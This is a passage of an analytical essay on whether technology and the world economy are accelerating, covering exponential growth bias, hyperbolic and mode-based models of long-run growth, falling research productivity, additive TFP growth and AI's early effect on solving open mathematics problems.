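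Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, that natural growth which looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rules out runaway growth. Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve, but not that the sequence of methods does. He thinks physical limits on computation will not matter before the 22nd century.

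Neither position is enough to predict a date. Each method that reaches its limit has to be replaced in time, and five successful replacements in computing do not guarantee one elsewhere. In passenger travel, no faster replacement for the jets of 1958 has lasted. Modis, meanwhile, needs to know where the ceiling is, which is very hard to estimate from early data.

Kurzweil says that his law applies to all technology but is measurable with remarkable precision in information technologies, such as memory chips, communications and DNA sequencing. Researchers would have to measure each technology separately to know how far the pattern extends.

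The law is weakest where nobody has measured a trend. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain and build an AI that could pass as human by 2029. Neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do this. Rennie, who also disputes Kurzweil's scoring of his own predictions, says Kurzweil dismissed such objections by appealing to Moore's law and the acceleration of technology. But the scientists' objection was about the size of the problem, and a trend in transistor counts does little to answer it.

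### Experiments on exponential growth bias

Kurzweil's psychological claim has much better support. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth *exponential growth bias*. They have studied it since at least 1975, when Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran experiments in which people had to extrapolate exponential series.

A follow-up, Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), shows how large the error can be. For example, an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975 grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Someone who adds the last yearly increase, 93, for each of the next five years gets 613, less than 3% of that.

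Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether people extrapolate exponential growth better when it is inverted and shown as a decline. An index that falls from 22,026 to 403 in the first five years should reach 3 in the tenth, which many people find easier to believe than the equivalent rise. Falling series reduced the error considerably, with both numbers and graphs. In the numerical conditions, about 25% of participants gave answers in line with the statistical norm. A forecaster could apply this by plotting the falling cost of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations per dollar.

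Seeing more data does not correct the bias. Wagenaar and Timmers varied how many points of a series people saw, and reported that extra points did not improve their extrapolations (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, 1978).

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on a real process that people cared about. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each day from 17 to 21 March 2020. The average answers rose almost in a straight line. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

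Later studies found the same pattern in graphs. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each extrapolated 20 figures. Their estimates were far too low when the axes were linear, especially when the figures showed a more advanced stage of an epidemic. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots. Participants extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones.

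People also underestimate how much a change in the growth rate matters. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked participants how far an epidemic would spread at a high and at a low growth rate, and how many cases the slower spread would avoid. The number of avoided cases should equal the difference between the first two answers. Among participants who estimated avoided cases first, 66% of those shown growth rates and 76% of those shown doubling times gave a number below that difference. The same error could affect technology forecasts, because a modest change in doubling time can move a distant event by decades.

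### From a biased mind to a wrong date

These experiments show that an off-the-cuff feeling that some technology is "a hundred years away" deserves little trust if the technology is growing exponentially, but not that it is growing that way or will keep doing so for long enough. The experimenters knew the right answer because they chose the series. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all exponential growth outside the laboratory happens against some limit, so an S-curve may be the better model over the long run.

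A forecaster who corrects for the bias can therefore overshoot. In the 2020 experiment by Romano and colleagues, both groups predicted more American COVID-19 deaths than occurred, because growth was already slowing. A sceptic who expected growth to slow would have come closer, even if they expected it only because they couldn't imagine exponential growth. The origin of a belief can affect how much weight to give it when there is no other evidence, but it cannot make the belief false.

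It is also hard to tell from a date alone whether someone reasoned linearly. Kurzweil describes a panel at which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but that this much progress would take only 25 calendar years. He took the laureate to be assuming a constant pace. But if the laureate was counting doublings, a constant pace already means exponential growth. Getting from a hundred years to 25 then requires the doubling time to shrink, and that claim needs its own evidence.

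Many informed critics accept exponential growth. Allen and Greaves's objection concerned software and basic science, and would stand even if hardware kept improving exponentially. The Skepticblog post calls Kurzweil's account of technological progress broadly correct, but doubts that it can predict any individual technology. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that people may have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds a century from now, and argues only that this is less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

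Fisher and Severini identify three disagreements that separate believers in transformative AI from sceptics: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame a prediction should cover, and what trajectory technology follows. Linear thinking is mainly relevant to the disagreement about trajectory, and evidence of faster progress will not persuade someone who doubts that a machine can be intelligent at all.

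Asking a sceptic for the doubling time and target behind their date shows whether they have made the linear mistake. If they accept that a technology doubles every year but expect a thousandfold improvement to take a century, they are off by about 90 years. But if they expect a century because they think the event requires a hundred doublings, their arithmetic is right. The disagreement is then about how much improvement the event requires, which experiments on how people read curves cannot settle.

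## Has the world economy accelerated over the long run?

The longest records for testing growth laws are estimates of world population and economic output, some of which go back a million years. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two millennia. If growth stayed on that curve, population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

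A little over 8 billion people were alive on that day. But population and output did grow far faster in the 20th century than when people first began farming, and researchers still disagree about whether that makes another acceleration likely.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated world population as

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until late 2026. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles each time the number of years left halves. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling was due in about 34 years and the one after that 17 years later. In the general growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, this means that *p* is about 2 and the growth rate is proportional to population itself.

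The curve typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%. The group calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to date the singularity to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They expected this shape because, although crowding slows the growth of most species, people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope with nature better than a smaller one.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The prediction's margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population within bounds.

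With that margin, the singularity could arrive as late as 2032, but population stopped following the curve long ago. Its growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the forecast came out, according to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The formula required the rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate in 2020 was about 1%, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

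Population stayed close to the formula for much longer. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. A 1987 follow-up article, listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The level of a quantity can therefore match a hyperbolic forecast for decades after its growth rate has stopped rising. The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives 27 billion people for the start of 2020 and 96 billion for the start of 2025.

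Population stopped following the curve because people chose to have fewer children. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology raised the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. The United Nations projects that population will peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as reported in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). A paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

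### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic theory to explain the hyperbola. One person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it, so a discovery can benefit everyone, whatever the size of the population. A larger population contains more potential inventors, whose ideas raise output. For most of history, as the economist Thomas Malthus had argued, extra output supported more people instead of making each person richer, and the larger population then produced still more ideas.

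A simple version of the model gives von Foerster's equation. Let *P* be population, *A* the level of technology, and output A × P^α, where α is below 1 because land is limited. If income per person always returns to subsistence, A × P^(α−1) stays constant, so population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of possible inventors, qP, then

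dP/dt = qP² / (1 − α)

which is hyperbolic growth with *p* = 2.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. According to Roodman, Kremer assumed that the growth rate rises with population raised to a power *B*, which equals *p* − 1. One of his estimates of *B* was 1.03, close to the 1 that the simple model predicts, and another, using data up to 1960, was 1.22. This is good evidence that growth sped up as population rose, but weaker evidence of why it did. Anything else that improved as population grew, such as trade or government, could produce a similar result.

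The end date also depends on the form of the equations. In 1988 the economist Ronald Lee combined much the same elements in a different mathematical form. His model produces double-exponential growth, like Kurzweil's curve for computing, and therefore has no end date.

Kremer's mechanism implies that once extra income stops producing extra people, growth will stop speeding up unless something else turns output into ideas. It does not predict when a new acceleration would begin.

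### Separate growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, separated by jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted three such periods to estimates of world output since 2 million BCE.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
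| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this view, a fast-growing activity usually slows when it reaches the limits of the surrounding economy. Very rarely, such an activity changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it. The model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004. The model also has more adjustable parameters, so we would expect some of that improvement.

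Hanson's model allows for slow transitions, which helps explain its surprisingly late date for industry. In the model, the world was still in the middle of that transition in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years, and the doubling time would eventually fall to 6.3 years.

Each mode grew about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the mode before hunting. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range rests on only three earlier jumps. A version with four simpler terms fitted almost as well and gave a next doubling time of a few weeks to four years.

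The date of the next jump is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the preferred model puts the jump in 1976 or 1996, both before the paper was revised. The simpler version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the number of doublings is taken from the brain-growth mode. Hanson concluded only that a jump might come within the next century.

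Growth since then has not followed the preferred model. According to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, whereas under the model the doubling time should have been falling from 15 years towards 6.3. This is evidence against the 6.3-year estimate, and so against the estimate of "weeks" that depends on it, more than against the idea that growth comes in modes.

A sequence of exponential modes can also end in a singularity. If a mode that doubles every two weeks lasted for eight doublings, it would be over in 16 weeks. A further mode 150 times as fast would last less than a day, and even an infinite series of such modes would end in a finite time. Hanson acknowledges that it may be quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series.

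### A hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to the single hyperbola but gave it a proper statistical treatment. In Roodman's model, the growth rate of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, is approximately

sY^B + δ + a random shock

where *Y* is GWP, *s* is a constant that sets the pace and δ is a steady rate of decay or growth. The shocks represent events such as epidemics, or the chance that someone invents the wheel a thousand years earlier. Each shock changes the level from which later growth proceeds, so its effects can build up over centuries.

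When the model is fitted to gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about 32% less time than the one before. In simulations starting from GWP in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the runs and eventually does so in almost all of them. Fitting the model to other data changes the 2047 date.

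| Data | Exponent *B* | Median year of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Another GWP series, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The fourth row matters most to forecasters. With data up to 2000, the model predicted divergence in 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data made the predicted date 16 years later, so the predicted singularity was only three years closer than it had been in 2000.

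The model's starting growth rate is also higher than the world's actual rate. Without the shocks, the time to divergence is 1/(B × growth rate). Divergence 28 years after 2019 would require output to be growing by about 6.5% a year already, but output that doubles in 19 years grows by only about 3.7% a year. Using the actual growth rate and the same exponent B moves the date to about 2069.

Roodman reports much of this misfit. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model expected, and since 1960 growth has repeatedly failed to speed up as much as predicted. The model does far worse with income per person, and a typical simulated history reaches infinite income by 6600 BCE. Even the claim that take-off was close to certain depends on where the data start. The chance that output never explodes is about one in six billion if the data start in 10,000 BCE, but 98% if they start in a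 million BCE.

Infinite output is also physically impossible, because the flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior limits production. In one of Roodman's simulations, output heads toward infinity but then collapses because growth has used up natural resources. He presents the model as an "outside view", based on long-run patterns instead of present circumstances, to weigh against the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. The model may show that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and it seems more useful for that than as a forecast for 2047.

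### How much can ancient data show?

No measurements of world output exist for 10,000 BCE, so Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year per person. He fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series has income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers often copied or adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

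Charts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows years before 2050, a hyperbola that diverges in 2050 appears as a straight line. But the choice of 2050 affects how straight the data look, especially the most recent points. Hanson avoids this by also plotting growth rates against the level of output, which makes the pattern look much noisier.

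The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in a review of this work that the data are too poor to establish that growth followed a smooth hyperbola. Using population figures up to 1700, he estimated that *B* lies between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. He thinks it at least as plausible that growth rose in a few episodes, because foraging, farming and industrial societies grew so differently. Farmers, unlike foragers, could accumulate land and animals, and industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research. Radiocarbon studies also suggest that population surged at different times in different regions as intensive farming began there, though he gave a one-in-three chance that such data are almost useless for settling the question.

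Roodman replied that much of this review tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer's simple model implies, when the important question is whether it is above 0. He is right that the curve diverges at a finite date for any positive *B*, but this does not settle the dispute, because Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 includes both zero and positive values. The size of *B* also strongly affects the date. With output growing by 3.7% a year, the curve diverges in about 27 years if *B* is 1, in 50 years if it is 0.55 and in more than 270 years if it is 0.1.

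The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a simpler test. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. The same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, which is too large an increase to be plausible even with data this uncertain, so growth must have sped up before the industrial revolution. But Christiano pointed out that the result depends heavily on the figure for the year 0. If output only doubled between then and 1500, constant growth would imply only about a hundredfold increase over the previous 10,000 years, which is much more plausible.

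Roodman's test of the ancient figures is only partly reassuring. Cutting the earliest figures by nearly two-thirds, and later ones by less, moves the median date to 2050. Raising them by a corresponding factor moves it to 2043. Both changes shift all the ancient figures in the same direction, so the test does not show what would happen if the timing of early growth were wrong.

Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes and that they may all be over. When he fitted his model to data ending in 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. But a history of episodes does not make another acceleration unlikely, since Hanson's model consists of episodes and predicts an even more abrupt change. Christiano also describes episodes, with accelerations happening somewhat at random and a significant chance of one each time the economy doubles. He would lower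 that chance now because growth has gone decades without speeding up.

Growth has been much faster in the last few centuries than in the previous ten thousand years, whichever model is right. But the data are too poor to show whether the increase was smooth or sudden, and forecasters need to know which to predict a date.

### The break around 1960 and the role of AI

The growth rates of population and world output both stopped rising in the decades after 1960. Kremer's mechanism explains why the two changes might be connected. Economies still used extra output to build more machines, but extra output no longer made the population grow faster, and machines such as tractors could not invent anything. Output and technology kept growing, but without the feedback that had made their growth accelerate.

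The evidence from rich countries does not fit this explanation neatly. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew by a fairly steady 1.7% a year. This may be partly because a rising share of people went into research, which could make up for slower population growth for a time.

If AI could do research, an economy could again turn output into researchers by building more computers, and much faster than people can raise and educate children. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a very large increase in output. The objections are that new ideas may become too hard to find, and that AI may not replace people in enough of the work.

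An example in Roodman's paper helps to separate these objections. It assumes that output can be reinvested in technology, capital, people and their skills. Each unit of output invested in technology raises the level of technology, *A*, by an amount proportional to A^φ, so if φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder. With his illustrative parameters, growth explodes as long as φ is above −9. American data for 1930–2015 suggest a φ of about −3. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the gain from a unit of investment to an eighth of what it was, but growth in the model still explodes.

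If the number of people and their skills are fixed, however, Roodman's formula requires φ to be above about −0.43, so there is no explosion at −3. If machines could do everything that people do, capital would take over people's whole role in production and the threshold would return to −9. A few essential tasks that still needed people could prevent this. The parameters are only illustrative, but they suggest that AI's ability to replace people matters more than whether ideas are getting harder to find.

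On this view, the timing of any new acceleration depends mainly on when AI can replace people across research and production, which can't be inferred from ancient growth rates. An acceleration would also take time to show up in figures for the whole economy. In Christiano's example, an automated sector doubles every one to two years. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten. At the same pace, a sector that made up 1% of the economy would add only about half a point, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

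## Is innovation slowing down in rich economies?

World economic growth stopped speeding up after about 1960, even though rich countries were putting far more people and money into research. Economists who doubt that technology is accelerating often start from this fact. They usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP rises when an economy produces more without using more workers, hours or machines.

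### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the research effort that produces it. If 10,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and 20,000 researchers later achieve the same 2%, research productivity has halved. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever.

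In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort across the US economy by dividing spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the average pay of male college graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so rising salaries do not count as extra effort. Between the 1930s and 2000–2014, effort rose 23-fold and yearly TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41.

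The same calculation for narrower fields gave similar results.

| Area | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Seed yields | about 5% | 14 years |
| Cancer and heart disease | Lower mortality | about 5% | 14 years |
| US firms | Firm-level growth | about 10% | 7 years |
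| US economy | TFP | 5.1% | 14 years |

The figure for firms is an average, but research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample. The firm data are poorer than those for chips, crops and medicine, but they make it less likely that Bloom and colleagues happened to choose unusual cases.

Research productivity has fallen across the economy as a whole as well as within individual fields, apart from a slight economy-wide rise between the 1980s and the 1990s. New fields have kept opening, as when electric power followed steam and semiconductors came later, much as Kurzweil expects new computing methods to replace old ones. But if these new fields had fully offset the declines within older ones, productivity across the economy would have held steady.

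### How chips kept doubling

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, even as research productivity fell. Chipmakers kept up the pace by using 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over 21 doublings, each took on average about 15% more research effort than the one before.

If research effort had stayed at its initial level for 42 years, progress would have been much slower. Assuming the difficulty of each improvement depended only on how dense chips already were, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight, and density would have risen about a thousandfold instead of two-millionfold. Density would then have followed the general growth equation with *p* of about 0.8, which is slower than exponential growth.

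Anyone who extends an exponential trend is therefore assuming that research effort will keep growing, and a sceptic who cites falling research productivity needs a reason to think that effort will stop growing. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen quickly because effort grew quickly, since more researchers use up the available ideas sooner. If so, a steep fall in research productivity can be a sign of fast progress.

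*Draft for comment*, an essay explaining the paper to non-economists, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation. The more serious worry is that the number of researchers may stop growing. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that the ideas themselves are the problem, but notes that current growth could become impossible to maintain if the research population ages and shrinks.

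The cause of a slowdown matters for forecasts because some causes are easier to remove than others. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams, and argued that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. Better tools for learning could ease that burden, but they would help less if few useful discoveries remained.

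### Growth by constant amounts

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The economist Thomas Philippon questions whether productivity was growing exponentially.

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US TFP for 1947–1983, then used each to forecast 1984–2019. The two fitted the early years about equally well, but the straight line gave a much better forecast. TFP had risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. With a constant annual increase of that size, the growth rate falls from 2.5% at the start to 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP has doubled, and to 1% after 60 years. On this view, steady linear growth explains the slowdown in percentage growth that has puzzled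 economists.

A straight line could also forecast better than an exponential by luck. To test this, Philippon (2023), in a revised version of the paper, simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential but fluctuated at random. The straight line beat the exponential by as much as it had in the real data in only about 2% of these histories, and in about 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

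Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a more demanding test, in which the additive model's yearly increment and the exponential model's growth rate could both drift over time. Using US data from 1890 to 2022, they repeatedly forecast TFP ten years ahead with each model, estimating the trend only from data available at the time. They then compared how much probability each model had assigned to the actual outcomes. They initially gave the exponential model a weight of 90%, but by the end almost all the weight had moved to the additive model. The additive model's mean squared error was less than half the exponential model's.

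The additive model also did better in 22 of the 23 countries compared. In South Korea and Taiwan, TFP rose in nearly straight lines even during the decades of "miracle growth". China's record was ambiguous because its growth picked up sharply around 1980.

Professional forecasters seem to have reached a similar view. Jones and colleagues converted ten-year forecasts of output per hour, published since 1992, into forecasts of TFP, and found that these fitted the additive model much better. Where the two differed, the additive model was usually closer to the outcome.

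These results are strong evidence against steady exponential growth in TFP since 1930, but weaker evidence that TFP rose in an exactly straight line. Jones and colleagues say their data could not rule out a gentler upward curve. The US series ends in 2022, just as generative AI was coming into wide use, so it cannot show whether AI has since raised productivity growth.

Living standards can grow faster than linearly even if TFP grows linearly. Higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines and buildings, so output per hour rises by a larger amount each year, though its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

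The additive model also changes which rich economies appear to be slowing. Philippon measured yearly TFP gains as a percentage of the US level in 1947.

| Economy | Yearly gain, 1947–1990 | Yearly gain, 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Sweden | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Denmark | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Euro area | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Japan | 2.9% | 1.2% |

By this measure, the United States, Sweden and Denmark did not slow down, while gains in the euro area and Japan fell by more than half. The euro area and Japan had been catching up with the United States, which would explain some of the fall, but their later gains were smaller than those in the United States.

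Research productivity still falls if growth is additive. If TFP rose by the same amount each year while research effort rose 23-fold, each unit of effort added about 1/23 as much at the end as at the start. This decline is smaller than 41-fold but still very large. Philippon says his result does not necessarily solve the puzzle.

### Long-range forecasts and rare breaks

The two models' forecasts diverge further over longer periods. Philippon used each to predict US output in 2060 from data up to 2020, holding population constant. The exponential model predicts that output will double, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6 times its 2020 level. The additive model predicts that it will reach 1.59 times that level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. His figures imply that under exponential growth, output doubles in about 2059 and quadruples in about 2097. Under additive growth, it doubles in about 2085 and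 quadruples in about 2189.

Those dates assume a constant yearly increment. But Philippon traced the technological frontier back to the 16th century, using Britain until 1930 and the United States afterwards, and found breaks in the increment around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

| Period | Yearly increment, as a share of the 1930 level | Yearly increment, as a share of the level when the period began |
|---|---|---|
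| Before 1650 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1650–1830 | 0.105% | 0.35% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46% | 0.94% |
| Since 1930 | 4.18% | 4.4% |

He connects the break around 1930 with the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Both are *general-purpose technologies*, which improve many other technologies and industries. The earliest break is less certain because he had no data on working hours for the early centuries and had to infer TFP from British income per person. Some of the apparent gain after 1650 may therefore come from people working more.

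If this account is right, technology has accelerated through rare jumps, with percentage growth slowing between them. Hanson's account also has jumps, but growth between them is exponential. On Philippon's account, a forecast based on recent decades would be reasonable until the next jump and badly wrong afterwards. Neither model predicted the break of the 1930s, so both produced forecasts for the 1950s that were too low.

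Philippon puts the chance of a new break at no more than 1% a year. At 1%, the chance of at least one break within 40 years is about one in three. A break as large as the one in 1930 would raise the yearly increase in TFP from 0.9% to 4.4% of today's level, so TFP would double in 23 years instead of 111. Three past breaks are too few to estimate reliably the chance or size of another.

### Were the great inventions unique?

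In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon argues that a cluster of great inventions, including electric light and power, the car, running water and indoor plumbing, transformed American life in the century after 1870. He doubts that anything will match that transformation.

Many of these changes could happen only once. A household that gets running water no longer has to carry it from a well, and no later improvement to the tap can save as much work. A country can move most of its people from farms to cities only once. Gordon thinks computers and the internet have had large effects on communication and entertainment but smaller ones on much of the rest of life. Bloom and colleagues summarise his view as being that the strong US productivity growth of 1996–2004 was a temporary blip, and that growth will at best return to the slower rates of 1973–1996.

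Gordon's argument explains well why the gains from a particular invention run out, but it is less useful for predicting whether another equally important invention will come along. Someone in 1900 could have correctly said that steam power and railways were unrepeatable and still been wrong about the next 50 years. Gordon's claim about the future therefore depends on how much the candidates for the next great invention, such as AI, can do.

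### Mismeasurement and delay

A common reply is that official figures miss much of the recent progress, because output statistics rely on what people pay and can leave out the value of free online services or better quality. Some growth is probably missing, but some was also missed with earlier inventions. This can explain a slowdown only if the missing part has grown over time.

Mismeasurement can explain even less of the fall in research productivity. Lower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two in the 41-fold fall, and a 23-fold increase in research effort accounts for the rest. Even if true growth in 2000–2014 was twice the official rate, research productivity still fell about 20-fold. The result for chips doesn't depend on prices because it is based on transistor counts.

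Research effort is also hard to measure. Jones and colleagues point out that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity and that figures from before the Second World War are usually missing. If firms now record as research some work they used to do informally, effort has grown by less than 23-fold. But this would explain the whole decline only if almost none of the measured increase in effort were real.

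A better reply to the claim that recent inventions are minor is that inventions can take decades to raise productivity. Gordon himself notes that much of the progress from electricity and engines came between 1928 and 1950, decades after they were invented. Weak productivity growth in the first years of a new technology is therefore poor evidence about its eventual effect. But people can defend any disappointing technology this way, so a forecaster who makes this argument should say when they expect the gains.

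### AI as extra research effort

AI could increase research effort without requiring more people. How much this would help depends on how quickly research gets harder as technology advances, and that rate varies widely between chips and the economy as a whole.

Suppose AI multiplied research effort by ten and effort then stayed constant. In chips, where each doubling takes about 15% more effort than the last, progress would stay above its original pace for about 17 doublings. In the whole economy, the same boost would wear off after much less growth. US TFP rose about 3.5-fold on Philippon's trend line between the mid-1930s and 2007, while research productivity fell 41-fold. If the difficulty of research depends only on the level of TFP already reached, TFP growth that started at 1% a year would jump to 10%, drop to 4% after five years and return to 1% after about 30, when TFP would have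 slightly more than doubled.

This calculation ignores any delay between a discovery and its use, so the early figures are too high. It also treats AI as a single increase in research effort. If that effort kept growing quickly as computing power and algorithms improved, growth could stay high for much longer. Unless AI research effort keeps multiplying, the evidence on research productivity makes a brief rise in growth from AI much easier to justify than a permanent one.

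### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a test of how much AI can change the pace of research in one field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 problems had been resolved by mathematicians and AI systems. They resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the new pace, annualized, is 16 times that record. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

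AI did not achieve this mainly by finding counterexamples to false conjectures, which can be easier than proving true ones. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The proportion was similar in a separate set of results that OpenAI published in October 2026, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and 21% were counterexamples.

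They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, counting them raises the cost per result about 11 times, to between $1,100 and $11,000. That still seems cheap compared with the months or years a mathematician may spend on an open problem. Research productivity in this field appears to have risen abruptly after AI arrived, whereas Bloom and colleagues found it falling nearly everywhere they looked.

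The count is a limited measure of progress. The number of mentions measures how famous a problem is, which may have little to do with its difficulty or usefulness. The list also has only 100 problems. At most 68 remained after the six-month burst, and the same pace would use them up in about 13 months, so the count must slow even if AI keeps improving.

Problems can also be recorded as solved years after they were actually solved. A website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. But Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people had solved some of these years earlier, and that in those cases the change only recorded a rediscovery or a check of the proof. Such delays are probably less of a concern for the most famous problems, since mathematicians would notice a solution quickly.

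Good problems may also become scarce. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that people were using up fruitful open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent endless new questions, such as what a very distant digit of pi is, but few lead to further insights. Faster research could make worthwhile ideas harder to find, as may have happened with chips, unless AI also becomes good at posing new problems.

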